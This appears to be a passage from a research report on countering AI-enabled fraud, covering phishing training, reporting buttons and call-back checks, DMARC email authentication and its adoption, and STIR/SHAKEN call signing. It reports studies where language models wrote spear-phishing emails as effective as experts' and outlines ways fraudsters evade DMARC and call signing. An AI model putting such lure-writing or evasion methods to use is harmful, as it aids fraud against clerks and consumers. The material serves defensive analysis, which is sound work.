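Better models may already write as persuasively as people do. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, to target 101 volunteers. Emails that AI had researched and written had a click rate of 54%, the same as emails by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing emails. Each group had only about 25 people. The volunteers had signed up to receive what the researchers called targeted marketing emails, which helps explain the high click rates.

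AI also removes many of the mistakes that inspection training teaches people to find. Participants in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) gave AI-written emails high ratings for natural language, and rated them somewhat more realistic than a separate group rated real phishing emails. A fluent message whose story fits the recipient's job counts as a hard lure on the NIST scale. Employees of the financial technology firm clicked on hard lures about twice as often as on easy ones.

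The story in a phishing email can still contain clues that it is fake. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, had GPT-4o write phishing emails to 180 US workers using increasing amounts of information about their jobs. Participants knew that the emails were simulated and said what they would do with each one. The odds that they would click rose by 28% with each level of detail, from the name of the workplace up to a colleague and a shared project. Wrong or vague details and requests through an unusual channel made them suspicious. Training could teach people to notice such mismatches, but an attacker with better information would make fewer of them.

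### Faces, voices and video

Training people to recognise synthetic media has the same weakness, because each new generator may remove the flaws that the last course taught them to look for. In the pooled review of deepfake studies described earlier, people did somewhat better when researchers helped them, but the help was not always training, so the result does not show how much training alone helps.

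People in these tests also knew they were looking for fakes. The contrast between laboratory and workplace studies of phishing suggests that the benefit would shrink in ordinary life, when people are thinking about something else.

Training may also make people more suspicious without making them more accurate, as happened with players of the online voice game after 2021. A trial of training therefore also has to count how often people reject genuine recordings. Click rates in the phishing trials do not measure the equivalent error, which is ignoring or deleting genuine emails.

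### Teaching people to report

The strongest case for training is that an employee who spots a phishing email can protect colleagues. If that person reports it quickly, the security team can remove copies from other inboxes, so the employer benefits even if most staff are fooled.

The company in Lain and colleagues' trial gave its staff a button for reporting suspicious emails. About 10% of the reports of simulated phishing arrived within five minutes and 30% to 40% within half an hour. The researchers estimated that if a campaign reached 100 employees, 8 to 25 would report it, and the first report would probably arrive within five minutes. Staff kept reporting throughout the 15 months, and those who were told they had caught a phishing email went on to report more.

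Of 7,191 reports about emails that were not part of the exercise, 3,531 were about harmless messages. Software sorted most of the reports, leaving the IT department with about 1.5 a day. In the last five months, the reports exposed 252 large phishing campaigns comprising 28,830 emails. Employees therefore don't need to be good at inspecting emails for reporting to work, as long as some of them are suspicious and software or IT staff check their reports.

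Reports do not always arrive before someone clicks. At the financial technology firm, Rozema and Davis compared the timing of the first report and the first click for 17 lures that had both. The report came first for nine of them, typically by about half an hour. Training did not significantly improve this.

Some evidence suggests that teaching people to report works better than teaching them to spot clues. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) studied 17 simulated phishing campaigns that a US university sent to 19,341 staff between 2016 and 2020. Employees who clicked saw an educational page. Clicking and then seeing a basic page raised their chance of clicking the next time by an estimated 6.2 percentage points. The rise was slightly larger when the page marked the warning signs on a copy of the email. It almost disappeared when the page urged people to report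 such emails and discussed the emotions or mental shortcuts involved.

The university did not assign the pages at random, and different pages followed different lures, so other differences between the campaigns could explain the pattern. A randomised comparison of the two lessons would be more convincing.

Personalised phishing could weaken this early warning. In Francia's survey, workers who did not intend to click were less likely to report an email, and more likely to delete it, the more personal it was. When every recipient gets a different message, the security team also cannot find the other messages by searching for the same text, though it can still search for a shared sender or domain. Czybik and colleagues note that sender names would have exposed their own campaign, and the attackers of August 2026 directed replies to their own domain.

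### Calling back on a known number

Reporting helps the next recipient, but a clerk with a $50,000 invoice has to decide whether to pay it. The trials provide little evidence about this decision because they measured clicks and reports, not payments. Lain's partner company planned to include a fake request from its chief executive, but cancelled that email after it caused confusion.

A call-back procedure lets the clerk decide without judging whether the email is genuine. Before paying a new supplier or changing a supplier's bank details, the clerk telephones the person who supposedly made the request. The number has to come from the company directory or an earlier contract, because a number in the message may belong to the attacker. The clerk asks whether the person made the request and reads out the amount and account number. If the call does not go through, the clerk holds the payment.

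Calling back on a known telephone number is a form of authentication, with the number serving as the key. Neither better writing nor a stolen mailbox helps the attacker. A cloned voice is much less useful when the clerk places the call, since the attacker would have to intercept it or have planted a false number in the directory. The Arup employee tried to resolve his doubts on a video call with the fraudsters. If he had first phoned the finance chief on a number from the directory, he would probably have uncovered the fraud before sending any money.

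The procedure fails if staff skip the call, and none of these trials measured how often trained staff make it. A message that claims to come from the chief executive and demands speed and secrecy pressures them to skip it. Employers can rely less on training by having the payment system hold any transfer to a new account until a second employee has recorded the call.

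## DMARC: authenticating the sender of an email

Calling back takes a clerk a few minutes, so a company can require it before a payment but not before every reply. Mail servers can run a much quicker check on each incoming message before anyone reads it. The check relies on DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance), a protocol that lets the owner of an internet domain such as example.com publish a rule for mail with that domain in the sender's address. The receiving server tests whether the owner authorised the message, and consults the rule if the test fails.

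Email needs such a test because a sender can type any address into the From line. Each message has a second sender address, the envelope address, which servers use to deliver the message and to return it if it is undeliverable. The recipient normally sees only the From address. The two often differ for legitimate reasons, such as when a company hires a service to send its newsletter.

### How a server checks one message

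Suppose a supplier that owns example.com sends the clerk an invoice from billing@example.com. The supplier's server connects to the clerk's mail provider and gives bounces@mail.example.com as the envelope address. The provider then makes three checks.

1. SPF (Sender Policy Framework) checks the sending server. The provider looks up mail.example.com in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's public directory of domains. The supplier has published a list there of the servers that may send its mail. The list could be as short as `v=spf1 ip4:192.0.2.10 -all`, which permits one network address and no others. The invoice came from that address, so SPF passes for mail.example.com.
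2. DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) checks a digital signature. The supplier's server signed the message with a private key and named example.com as the signing domain. The provider fetches the matching public key from the DNS entries of example.com and verifies the signature, so DKIM passes for example.com.
3. DMARC compares these two domains with the one in the visible From address. Under the default setting, domains align if they belong to the same organisation's registered domain. Both mail.example.com and example.com therefore align with billing@example.com. One of them would have been enough, and the message passes.

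Now a fraudster sends the clerk a fake invoice that also shows billing@example.com as the sender. The fraudster owns example.net, has published an SPF list for it, and signs the message with that domain's key. SPF and DKIM both pass for example.net, so a provider that ran only those checks would find nothing wrong. DMARC fails because example.net does not align with example.com, and the provider looks up what the supplier wants done with such mail.

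This design ties a public key to a domain without certificates, because only someone who controls a domain such as example.com can put a key in its DNS entries. An older technology, S/MIME, lets individual people sign their email, but every correspondent needs the right keys. Herr and Levine (2026) explain in the current standard, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, that DMARC's developers left S/MIME out largely because distributing those keys is so cumbersome. S/MIME has spread in government and a few other sectors but not across the general internet.

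DMARC's simpler design proves less because it authenticates only the domain and does not check the part of the address before the @ sign. A pass therefore cannot show whether the finance chief or a colleague on the same system sent a message.

### Reading a DMARC record

A domain's owner publishes its DMARC policy as a line of text in DNS, under the domain's name with "_dmarc" in front. Herr and Levine give this sample for example.com:

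`v=DMARC1; p=reject; aspf=r; rua=mailto:dmarc-feedback@example.com`

The first item identifies the text as a DMARC record. The second is the policy for messages that fail, and it can take three values:

- `p=none` expresses no preference, so the receiver treats the message as it otherwise would.
- `p=quarantine` marks the message as suspicious, and receivers usually put it in the spam folder.
- `p=reject` asks the receiver to refuse the message.

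The item `aspf=r` selects relaxed alignment for SPF, the default. With strict alignment, the domains would have to be identical, so mail.example.com would no longer match example.com. The last item is an address for reports. Receivers that support reporting send the owner a summary there, usually daily, of which servers sent mail under the domain and whether that mail passed.

With this record, the clerk's provider would normally refuse the fake invoice while the fraudster's server was still connected, so the clerk would never see it. With `p=none`, the provider would apply its usual spam filters to the invoice, which might well reach the inbox.

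The policy is only a request. Receivers can deliver a message that fails under `p=reject`, or block one that passes. Google says in its *Email sender guidelines FAQ* that it generally follows the sending domain's policy.

### From voluntary protocol to mandate

DMARC entered the RFC series, the internet's main collection of technical specifications, as RFC 7489 in March 2015. That version was an informational document from outside the formal standards process, and nobody had to use it.

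The US government made DMARC compulsory for its civilian agencies in October 2017. CISA's *BOD 18-01*, a directive from the Department of Homeland Security, gave them 90 days to publish a record with at least `p=none` and one year to reach `p=reject`. The email security company Agari found that 34% of federal agencies had DMARC that November and 47% had it in December, according to eWEEK's *US Government Enforces DMARC Email Security Reject Policies*.

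Mailbox providers then pushed senders to authenticate their email. Kumaran (2023) reported in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* that the number of unauthenticated messages Gmail users received fell by 75% after Gmail began requiring some form of authentication in 2022. The post also announced stricter rules for bulk senders, which Yahoo backed. Since February 2024, anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts must use both SPF and DKIM, align at least one of them with the From address, and publish a DMARC record with a policy of at least `p=none`. A sender who reaches that volume even once is permanently classed as a bulk sender.

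Google introduced the penalties gradually and did not enforce the DMARC record requirement until at least June 2024. Microsoft's rules for bulk senders took effect in May 2025, according to Valimail's *The State of DMARC in 2026*. In November 2025, Gmail tightened enforcement with temporary and permanent rejections of mail that broke the rules. The requirements themselves did not change, according to Spam Resource's *Google warns* (2025).

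The revised standard came out in May 2026 as RFC 9989, with companion documents on summary reports (RFC 9990) and reports about individual failures (RFC 9991). Together they replace RFC 7489 and make DMARC a Proposed Standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that maintains most internet protocols. Existing records keep working. The editors replaced a setting that applied the policy to a chosen percentage of failing mail with a simple test flag, because receivers had rarely applied the percentage accurately. They also added a warning about `p=reject` that conflicts with the advice agencies and vendors have given for years.

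### Publishing a record and enforcing it

A domain that publishes `p=none` counts as having adopted DMARC, although its owner has asked receivers to do nothing about forgeries. Reports of DMARC adoption should therefore also give the share of domains that publish `p=quarantine` or `p=reject`. Both figures depend heavily on which domains are counted.

EasyDMARC (2026), a company that sells DMARC services, found DMARC records on 52.1% of 1.8 million leading domains, up from 47.7% in 2025. Azad, who writes for the rival service DMARCguard, reports a scan of 5.5 million ranked domains in February 2026. Berezin, in *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, an article on the RIPE internet registry's research site, counted records among the million most popular domains on 18 July 2026. The Internet Society studied a different set of domains. Some percentages in the table were calculated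 from these sources' counts.

| Source | Domains examined | Publish a record | Enforce, as a share of all domains | Enforce, as a share of publishers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EasyDMARC | 1.8 million | 52.1% | 22.9% | 43.9% |
| Azad | 5.5 million | 30.4% | 12.8% | 42.0% |
| Berezin | 1 million | about 46% | about 22% | 46.9% |
| Internet Society | a separate selection | 58.1% | 37.2% | 64.0% |

In three of the four samples, most domains that publish a DMARC record do not enforce it. The Internet Society found higher rates of both publishing and enforcement, probably because of the domains it observed.

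Whether enforcement is growing depends on the measure. Berezin describes a plateau and found that the share of domains with a DMARC record that enforce it fell by 0.44 percentage points, though over only 30 days. Valimail, which tracks several thousand domains by industry, found that the share enforcing rose from 35% to 42% during 2025. Both can be right, because Valimail divides by all the domains it tracks and Berezin only by those with a record. For example, 40 of 100 domains might publish a record and 20 enforce it. If 60 publish and 28 enforce a year later, enforcement has risen from 20% to 28% of all domains but fallen from 50% to 47% of those with a record. More domains are protected in this case, but the number with `p=none` has grown even faster.

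Many domain owners seem to have published these records just to complete a checklist. Berezin found 58,064 domains with the same text, `v=DMARC1; p=none;`, and another 32,682 with that text minus the final semicolon. Together these are a fifth of the records in his data. They contain no address for reports, so the domain owners cannot learn who is sending mail in their name.

DMARC adoption is much higher among large companies. EasyDMARC found that 95% of the Fortune 500 publish a record and more than 80% enforce one. Among the fast-growing private companies of the Inc. 5000, just over half still used `p=none`.

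### Why the mandates stopped at p=none

The 2024 rules clearly increased publication of DMARC records. Valimail's *DMARC growth in 2024* (2024) credits them with more than half a million new records among the top 10 million domains by the end of February 2024. Dark Reading, also using Valimail's data, reported that the number of domains adding a record each month doubled, from about 55,000 in 2023 to 110,000 in the third quarter of 2024. Many of the new domains chose `p=none`, which fully complies with the Google, Yahoo and Microsoft rules, as Azad shows by quoting all three.

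The providers had a sound reason to start there, because moving to `p=reject` is risky for a company that does not yet authenticate all its genuine mail. If a company sends 100,000 messages a month and 97% pass, receivers that follow the policy will refuse 3,000 real messages, such as payslips or password resets. Few large organisations know every system that sends in their name. Herr and Levine advise domain owners to begin with `p=none`, use the reports to find forgotten servers and outside services, and fix those before tightening the policy.

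That work can be tedious because an owner has to configure each outside service separately, and the reports arrive in a format meant for software. SPF also allows only ten further DNS lookups per check, and a check that exceeds this limit returns an error. Azad found that 4.8% of domains with an SPF record exceed it.

Still, difficulty explains only part of the delay. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted by Azad, reports that most organisations can leave `p=none` after six to eight weeks. Herr and Levine allow for many months. By July 2026, almost two and a half years had passed since Google's rules took effect. The federal directive had set a deadline for `p=none` and a later one for `p=reject`, but the mailbox providers set a deadline only for `p=none`.

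The providers also get most of what they need from the first step. Once a sender's mail passes an aligned check, Gmail can link it to a domain and judge that domain by its record of spam complaints, whatever the domain's policy. A stricter policy mainly benefits the domain's owner and the people who might receive forgeries, while the provider would have to handle complaints about missing mail.

Google's penalties follow the same priorities. Bulk mail that fails authentication or alignment can go to spam or bounce. The only penalty Google lists for a missing DMARC record is the loss of help with delivery problems, although an error code on the same page shows that Gmail may also slow the sender's mail. The page lists no permanent rejection code for a missing record. Google does not penalize senders for staying at `p=none`.

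Stricter enforcement of the same requirements did not change this. Valimail saw no large jump in adoption after Microsoft's rules in May 2025 or Gmail's stricter enforcement that November. EasyDMARC's chief executive argues that many organisations will stay in monitoring mode unless providers and regulators keep pressing them. His company would profit from that, but the adoption data support his argument.

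### Less unauthenticated mail, but not less fraud

In October 2024, Google released figures on the effect of the bulk-sender rules. Dark Reading reported Google's figures that Gmail users had received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages and that senders had sent 265 billion fewer of them so far that year. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* reports the same figures and Google's statement that 50% more bulk senders had begun to follow good security practice.

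This is a large effect for a rule that required senders to add a few lines of configuration. But if the two figures come from the same comparison, about 140 billion unauthenticated messages still arrived.

An unauthenticated message is also not necessarily fraudulent. If a shop that has always sent its newsletter without SPF or DKIM sets them up, the number of unauthenticated messages falls, but no forgeries have been stopped. The number also falls if a spammer registers a domain and starts signing every message. Google has not published how much of the fall in unauthenticated mail came from forgers giving up.

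Another Google figure comes closer to measuring fraud. *Email scams surge over the holiday* states that Gmail users reported 35% fewer scams in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier. Google attributed the drop to all the security features it had added that year and did not separate the effect of authentication.

Reported losses from business email compromise fell slightly in 2024, the year the rules took effect, but rose above their 2023 level in 2025. APNIC's *The D(M)ARC side of the email reporting system* (2024) gives losses of $2.9 billion and 21,489 complaints to the FBI for 2023. DMARCguard's *Email Authentication 2026* gives $2.77 billion and 21,442 complaints for 2024. In 2025 losses rose to $3.05 billion and complaints to 24,768, as Azad notes. These totals don't prove that the rules failed, since losses might have grown faster without them, and many victims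 never report. But reported fraud has not fallen as unauthenticated mail has.

The rules are unlikely to have a large effect on this type of fraud because their scope is limited. Google applies them to mail sent to personal Gmail accounts but exempts Google Workspace, the version that companies use. They therefore do not cover mail sent to a company's accounts department, even if Google runs the company's mail. The rules are also aimed at bulk senders, and someone impersonating one supplier to one clerk may send only a handful of messages.

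### What still gets through

DMARC stops one kind of forgery, in which the attacker puts somebody else's exact domain in the From address. Fraudsters can get around it in several ways.

The easiest way around DMARC is to forge only the display name, the text that mail programs show beside or instead of the address. In the August 2026 campaign, emails carried an executive's name but came from unrelated addresses. DMARC checks the domain in the From address, which in these emails was not the executive's company's, so even a perfect `p=reject` policy at that company would not apply. Herr and Levine place display names outside the protocol's scope.

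An attacker who registers a lookalike domain such as examp1e.com, with the digit 1 in place of the letter l, can publish valid SPF, DKIM and DMARC records for it, so messages from that domain pass DMARC.

Invoices sent from a supplier's hijacked mailbox also pass DMARC, because the supplier's own server signs them. Attackers can also send phishing emails through legitimate services such as Dropbox. Someone who gains control of the DNS entries for an abandoned subdomain of example.com can send mail as example.com itself and pass DMARC under relaxed alignment.

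These methods appear to be common. BetaNews reports in *62 percent of phishing emails pass DMARC checks* that the security company Darktrace detected 17.8 million phishing emails among its customers between December 2023 and July 2024, and that 62% of them passed DMARC. The share among all phishing emails sent may be lower, because mail providers could have rejected some failing messages before they reached Darktrace's software. Darktrace also has a commercial interest in the figure, since it sells filters for mail that authentication misses. Even so, millions of phishing emails passed, and a receiver that treated a DMARC pass as a sign of safety would have let them in.

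Blocking exact forgeries of a domain is still worthwhile, because they let an attacker show the correct address without breaking into anything. Once receivers block them, the attacker has to take over a real mailbox or subdomain to achieve the same result, or use a different domain, which a security team can search for and block.

### Broken mailing lists

Enforcement also blocks some legitimate mail, especially mail sent through mailing lists. Suppose Bob, whose employer owns example.com and publishes `p=reject`, writes to a discussion list. The list's server adds a footer and forwards the message to subscribers. SPF passes for the list's domain, but that domain doesn't align with Bob's address. The footer changes the signed text, so the DKIM signature fails. The message therefore fails DMARC, and the subscribers' providers refuse it.

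The refusals can also harm people who have nothing to do with Bob's employer. The list's software may treat the refusals as a sign that the subscribers' addresses no longer work, and remove them from the list.

Plain forwarding, such as from a graduate's lifelong university address, causes less trouble. The forwarding server is not on the original sender's SPF list, but it usually does not change the text, so the DKIM signature remains valid. For this reason, the standard forbids domains with `p=reject` from relying on SPF alone.

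List operators have adapted by replacing the author's address in the From line. Bob's message might arrive from bob=example.com@user.somelist.example, which passes DMARC because the list owns that domain. Readers then no longer see the author's real address in the line that DMARC was supposed to make trustworthy. Engineers have spent a decade on methods that would leave the address unchanged, but none has been widely adopted.

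Under the 2026 standard, domains whose users might post to mailing lists should therefore not publish `p=reject`, and receivers must not reject a message solely because of that policy. Without other evidence, receivers should treat the message as if the policy were `p=quarantine`. In contrast, CISA calls `p=reject` the strongest protection in its directive and requires it on every agency domain, including those where staff send ordinary mail.

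The two positions reflect different potential losses. A bank that sends only statements and alerts has no list subscribers to protect and much to lose from forgeries, so `p=reject` suits it. A university has list subscribers to protect and less to lose from forgeries, so `p=quarantine` suits it better, and still keeps most forgeries out of the inbox. A large organisation can also put its automated mail on a separate domain with the stricter policy. Herr and Levine doubt that their advice will change much, because few receivers make allowances for forwarded mail and few organisations consider the effect on lists. Google does exempt forwarded and list messages from its own alignment rule.

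### Small servers and two large providers

Authentication is also harder for people who run their own mail servers. Someone with a single machine has to maintain the SPF list, the DKIM keys and the DMARC record, process the reports, and still persuade the large providers to accept the mail. Sean Kamath, a reader of Berezin's article, runs two small servers for his family's domains. He wrote that Google usually marks his mail as spam and that he fears a stricter policy would make things worse. He has no time to process the reports.

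The share of popular mail-receiving domains that run their own mail servers fell from 44.6% in 2016 to 22.4% by July 2026. Google Workspace received mail for 21.8% of these domains and Microsoft 365 for 16.8%, or 38.6% between them. The next largest provider Berezin could identify had 1.9%. These are shares of domains, not of messages, and they leave out personal accounts, though Gmail alone has more than 2.5 billion users.

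The bulk-sender rules cannot have caused most of this shift. Jukka Ruohonen, another commenter, put the two companies' combined share at about 24% in late 2019, using a somewhat looser definition. The share therefore grew by about two percentage points a year, and most of that growth probably came before 2024. Companies have other reasons to buy email as a service, including spam filtering and not having to maintain a server, though the rules add one more task for those that stay independent.

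Using a large email provider seems to make a domain more likely to publish a DMARC record, but not to enforce it. After adjusting for popularity, the Internet Society found DMARC records on 89.4% of domains that use Microsoft 365 and 80.6% of those that use Google Workspace, compared with 58.1% overall. Of the domains with a record, 68.3% of those using Microsoft 365 and 62.1% of those using Google Workspace enforced it, close to the overall 64.0%. The providers may not account for all of the difference in publication rates, because better-organised companies may be more likely to buy these services.

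Concentration also gave the 2024 rules their force, since senders can ignore a specification but few businesses can risk having Gmail refuse their mail. It means that a faulty filter or an outage at either company affects more than a third of popular domains at once, and it lets a provider change the terms for everyone else. Google already expects that bulk senders will eventually have to align both SPF and DKIM, although the published standard does not require both for a pass.

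## STIR/SHAKEN: signing the caller's number

A caller can make somebody else's number appear on the recipient's screen, much as an email sender can fake an address. Regulators call this spoofing. Some of it is legitimate, such as when a business shows its main number on all outgoing calls. But fraudsters use it to pose as banks or government offices, often in robocalls, which are automatically dialled calls that usually play a recorded or artificial voice. In one of the most common US robocall scams of early 2025, callers displayed the tax authority's real numbers and threatened people with arrest over invented debts, according to TNS (2025), a company that sells call-analysis software to carriers.

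US telephone companies now sign calls under the STIR/SHAKEN framework. STIR (Secure Telephone Identity Revisited) is the group of internet engineers that wrote the signing protocols, and SHAKEN (Signature-based Handling of Asserted information using toKENs) is the telephone industry's specification for using them. Congress required call signing by law, whereas large mailbox providers pushed senders into adopting DMARC.

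### How a company signs and checks a call

Suppose the finance chief calls the clerk from 212-555-0100. They use different phone companies, both of which carry calls over the Internet Protocol (IP).

1. The finance chief's company decides how far it can vouch for the caller. It records this as an attestation level: A, B or C.
2. Its software writes a short token containing the calling number, the number called, the time and the attestation level. It signs the token with the company's private key and attaches it to the message that sets up the call, along with the web address of the company's certificate.
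3. Any companies in between pass the token along.
4. The clerk's company fetches the certificate, checks that an approved authority issued it, and verifies the signature. It also checks that the number in the token matches the one the call displays. It can then use the result to help decide whether to connect, label or block the call.

The token includes the time and the number called so that a fraudster cannot copy it from one call and attach it to another.

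The industry standard defines the three attestation levels:

- A, or full attestation, means that the company knows its customer and has verified the customer's right to use the number.
- B, or partial attestation, means that the company knows its customer but has not verified the right to the number.
- C, or gateway attestation, means that the company put the call onto the network but cannot vouch for its source. A US company might give a C to a call that it received from a foreign carrier.

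The telephone company, not the caller, signs the call. The certificate names that company, so a valid signature proves which company vouched for the call. The recipient's side has to trust the company's judgement of its own customer, who pays it to carry the calls.

The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a proposal from the US telephone regulator, describes how the industry controls who may sign calls. A Governance Authority sets the policies. A Policy Administrator, currently the company iconectiv, issues the tokens that telephone companies need to apply for certificates. Eleven approved certification authorities issue the certificates, which expire, so each company must keep showing that it is authorised. A company may hire a specialist to do the signing, but it must choose the attestation levels itself and use its own certificate.

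STIR/SHAKEN works only on IP networks. Older, circuit-switched networks set up calls with a different kind of message that has no place for the token. If a call starts on an IP network, crosses an older one and returns to IP, it arrives unsigned even though the first company signed it correctly.

### A mandate with a gap

The TRACED Act of 2019 required the FCC to mandate call signing. The FCC phased in the requirement, starting with the largest companies in June 2021. The third and last major deadline, 30 June 2023, extended it to all IP-based providers' networks, according to TNS's *Mind the STIR/SHAKEN Gap* (2023). Companies that still ran older equipment did not have to sign calls on it.

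The FCC also gave some providers extensions. The Act requires it to reassess these extensions every year and to review how well the technology works (Mintz, *Telephone and Texting Compliance News*, 2025). In 2025 the FCC proposed requiring authentication on non-IP networks too.

The rules require the receiving company to check signatures, but not to block a call just because it is unsigned. As with a DMARC record set to `p=none`, the check takes place, but the unsigned call can still get through.

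### How many calls arrive signed

The largest US carriers sign most of the calls they exchange, but the share did not grow between 2023 and 2025. TNS (2024) put it at 85% in 2023 for traffic between seven carriers, including Verizon, T-Mobile and AT&T. It was 84% in the first half of 2025, and TNS (2026) gives 85% for the full year. More than 90% of the signed calls had A-level attestation.

Calls from smaller carriers are much less likely to have signatures. TNS found them on 21% of calls from carriers outside the top group in the first half of 2025, and on 17.5% of calls between smaller carriers over the full year. The two figures may cover slightly different sets of calls, so they do not show that the rate fell. TNS attributes the low rates to the slow and costly replacement of older networks.

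TransNexus, which sells call-signing software, measures calls when they reach its customers. In its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025*, 44.4% of calls arrived with a signature. A-level calls made up 30.1% of all arriving calls, B-level calls 3.3% and C-level calls 8.3%.

The two companies' figures differ because they measure different routes. The seven large carriers mostly hand calls to each other over direct IP connections, where nothing removes the signature. TransNexus' customers also receive calls from small carriers and through intermediaries, and some of those calls have crossed an older network. If a company received half its calls over routes where 85% are signed and half over routes where 17.5% are signed, about 51% of its calls would be signed.

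Coverage has since risen, from an 18-month low of 38.0% in September 2025 (TransNexus, *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025*, 2025) to 54.8% in August 2026, the highest share TransNexus has recorded. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) gives 33.8% for A-level calls, 5.7% for B and 8.0% for C. These add up to 47.5%, leaving 7.3 points that TransNexus does not explain, up from 2.7 in December. Nearly half of the growth since December therefore consists of signed calls with no reported level. The sample may also have changed, since TransNexus described its customers as "well over a hundred" providers in December and "hundreds" in August.

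### Robocallers sign too

A signed call may still be unwanted. TransNexus reports the robocall rate at each attestation level, which allows a rough estimate of how many robocalls are signed. The table applies the August 2026 rates to 10,000 arriving calls. The fourth row is the total minus the first three rows.

| Attestation on arrival | Calls | Robocalls | Robocalls as a share of these calls |
|---|---|---|---|
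| A | 3,380 | 54 | 1.6% |
| B | 570 | 22 | 3.8% |
| C | 800 | 62 | 7.8% |
| Unsigned, or no level reported | 5,250 | 182 | about 3.5% |
| All calls | 10,000 | 320 | 3.2% |

On this estimate, at least 138 of the 320 robocalls, or 43%, were signed. This assumes that the overall rate of 3.2% includes unsigned calls, as TransNexus' wording suggests. If it covers only signed calls, these figures are not enough to calculate the share of robocalls that were signed.

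The attestation level is more informative than whether a call is signed. A-level calls were half as likely as the average call to be robocalls, and C-level calls were more than twice as likely. Unsigned calls were about as likely as average, which makes sense if most of them lost their signatures in transit and their callers weren't trying to conceal their identity.

But the companies with the highest share of robocalls also give most of their calls an A-level attestation. Each month TransNexus looks at the ten worst signers by this measure. In December 2025 they gave an A to 88.1% of the calls they signed. By August 2026 this had fallen to 71%, and 27% of their calls had a C. TransNexus advises receiving companies to judge each signer by its record, much as Gmail judges a domain by its spam complaints.

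A fraudulent call can also correctly receive an A attestation. TNS describes the use of SIM boxes, devices that place calls through many mobile SIM cards and are often controlled from abroad. The mobile carrier gives these calls an A because they come from its own subscribers' numbers.

### Volume and losses

Robocalls became less frequent during 2025, but signing probably does not explain the drop, since the share of calls arriving signed was also falling during part of the decline, to its low point in September. *U.S. Consumers Received Just Under 3.8 Billion Robocalls in October 2025* (2025), from YouMail, which makes a call-blocking app, reports that monthly volume fell 24% from its April peak. October's total was also nearly 24% below the almost 4.9 billion of October 2024, which Telecompetitor reports was 6.5% more than a year before. Volume was so high before the decline that the total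 for January to October, 44.5 billion, was still almost 2% higher than a year earlier. YouMail's count includes legal robocalls, such as appointment reminders.

There is less evidence on whether signing has reduced financial losses. Americans lost nearly $2 billion to scam robocalls and texts in 2025 and received more than 29.6 billion of them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Pushes Federal Government to Strengthen ‘Know Your Upstream Provider’* (2026). One year's total is not enough to tell whether losses have fallen since signing began, and this total includes losses from text messages, which STIR/SHAKEN does not sign.

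### Tracing and blocking

Supporters of STIR/SHAKEN argue that it should be judged by what it lets telephone companies and investigators do. A call may pass through several companies, and without a signature, an investigator has to trace it back one company at a time, starting with the last. A signature identifies the company that vouched for the call, so the investigator can often go straight there. The FCC adds that carriers' software uses attestations to block or label suspicious calls, and the differences between attestation levels in the TransNexus data suggest they are useful for this. In a statement on caller names, the FCC also credits the framework with making spoofing harder.

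Once investigators have found a company that keeps passing on illegal calls, the FCC can cut it off, as it did with a provider called Belthrough in March 2026. According to TLP's *FCC Releases Final Determination and Removal Robocalling Order for Belthrough* (2026), the FCC had notified the company of suspected illegal traffic the previous September. Belthrough did not respond meaningfully and kept transmitting robocalls that impersonated banks, internet providers and border officials. The FCC then ordered every company that received calls directly from Belthrough to block them. Keith's *FCC Orders Providers to Block Digital Solutions Over Robocall Violations* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the FCC ordered the blocking of another provider, Digital Solutions, which had also failed to correct its filing in the database that companies must join before others may accept their calls.

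These orders stop all of a company's calls at once. But Belthrough kept sending calls for months after the first notice, and its owners or customers could move to another provider in less time than that. Calls could also be traced before STIR/SHAKEN, though more slowly, and neither order shows how much the signatures contributed.

### What the FCC thinks went wrong

The FCC itself says the system relies too much on the good conduct of telephone companies. In its May 2026 proposal, it notes that signing works only if companies give proper attestations, tracing only if they answer questions, and blocking only if they actually block calls. It also quotes TNS's comment that bad actors look for the entry points with the weakest protections. Robocallers who can obtain real numbers don't need to spoof, and in December 2025 the FCC (2025) had already complained that they were getting around call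 signing through the growing number of internet telephone companies with access to phone numbers.

The proposal would turn several expectations into rules. The FCC's *Enhancing STIR-SHAKEN to Combat Illegal Robocalls* (2026), a summary of the draft, lists the main changes:

- Every company would have to investigate and monitor the companies that send it calls, and refuse service to likely sources of illegal ones.
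- FCC rules would define the three attestation levels, say what a company must do before giving each one, and prohibit improper attestations.
- Companies that serve callers directly would have to choose the attestation level themselves.
- The FCC would end the two remaining hardship extensions and ban companies from deliberately routing calls so as to remove the signature. TransNexus suspects that some signers already do this to hide their identity.
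- Intermediate companies would have to sign any unsigned calls they receive, and companies would have to block unauthenticated calls.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says the blocking rule would apply to IP calls at every point on their route. It would be the first general rule to block calls because they lack a signature, and at current signing rates it would be very disruptive on its own. By the August estimate, a company that blocked every unsigned call would block about 28 other calls for each robocall.

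The duty on intermediate companies is meant to get calls signed before they reach the recipient's company. An intermediary seldom knows the caller, so it could usually give only a C-level attestation. The share of calls that are signed would rise quickly, but many of the new signatures would identify a company in the middle of the route without reliably verifying the number displayed. These signatures would still shorten the process of tracing a call to its source.

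The FCC does not appear to have adopted the proposal by early December 2026. A July document from the FCC (2026) still treats its definitions as proposed, and in September 49 state attorneys general filed comments urging the regulator to strengthen it. A robocall measure that the FCC did pass, on 19 November, bars several Chinese telecoms companies from direct access to US phone numbers, according to Phillips (2026), in *Fed up with robocalls?*

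### A cloned voice on a signed call

The signed token contains phone numbers, a time and an attestation level, but nothing about the sound of the call. A valid signature therefore doesn't show whether the voice is a live person, a recording or an AI clone.

In the best-known US case, thousands of people received a robocall in January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice told them to save their vote for November. Their screens showed the number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party. Lingo Telecom, which put the calls onto the network, had signed them with an A although the caller had no right to that number. Lingo later agreed to pay the FCC $1 million. The caller wanted to influence an election, but a thief could use the same method to take money.

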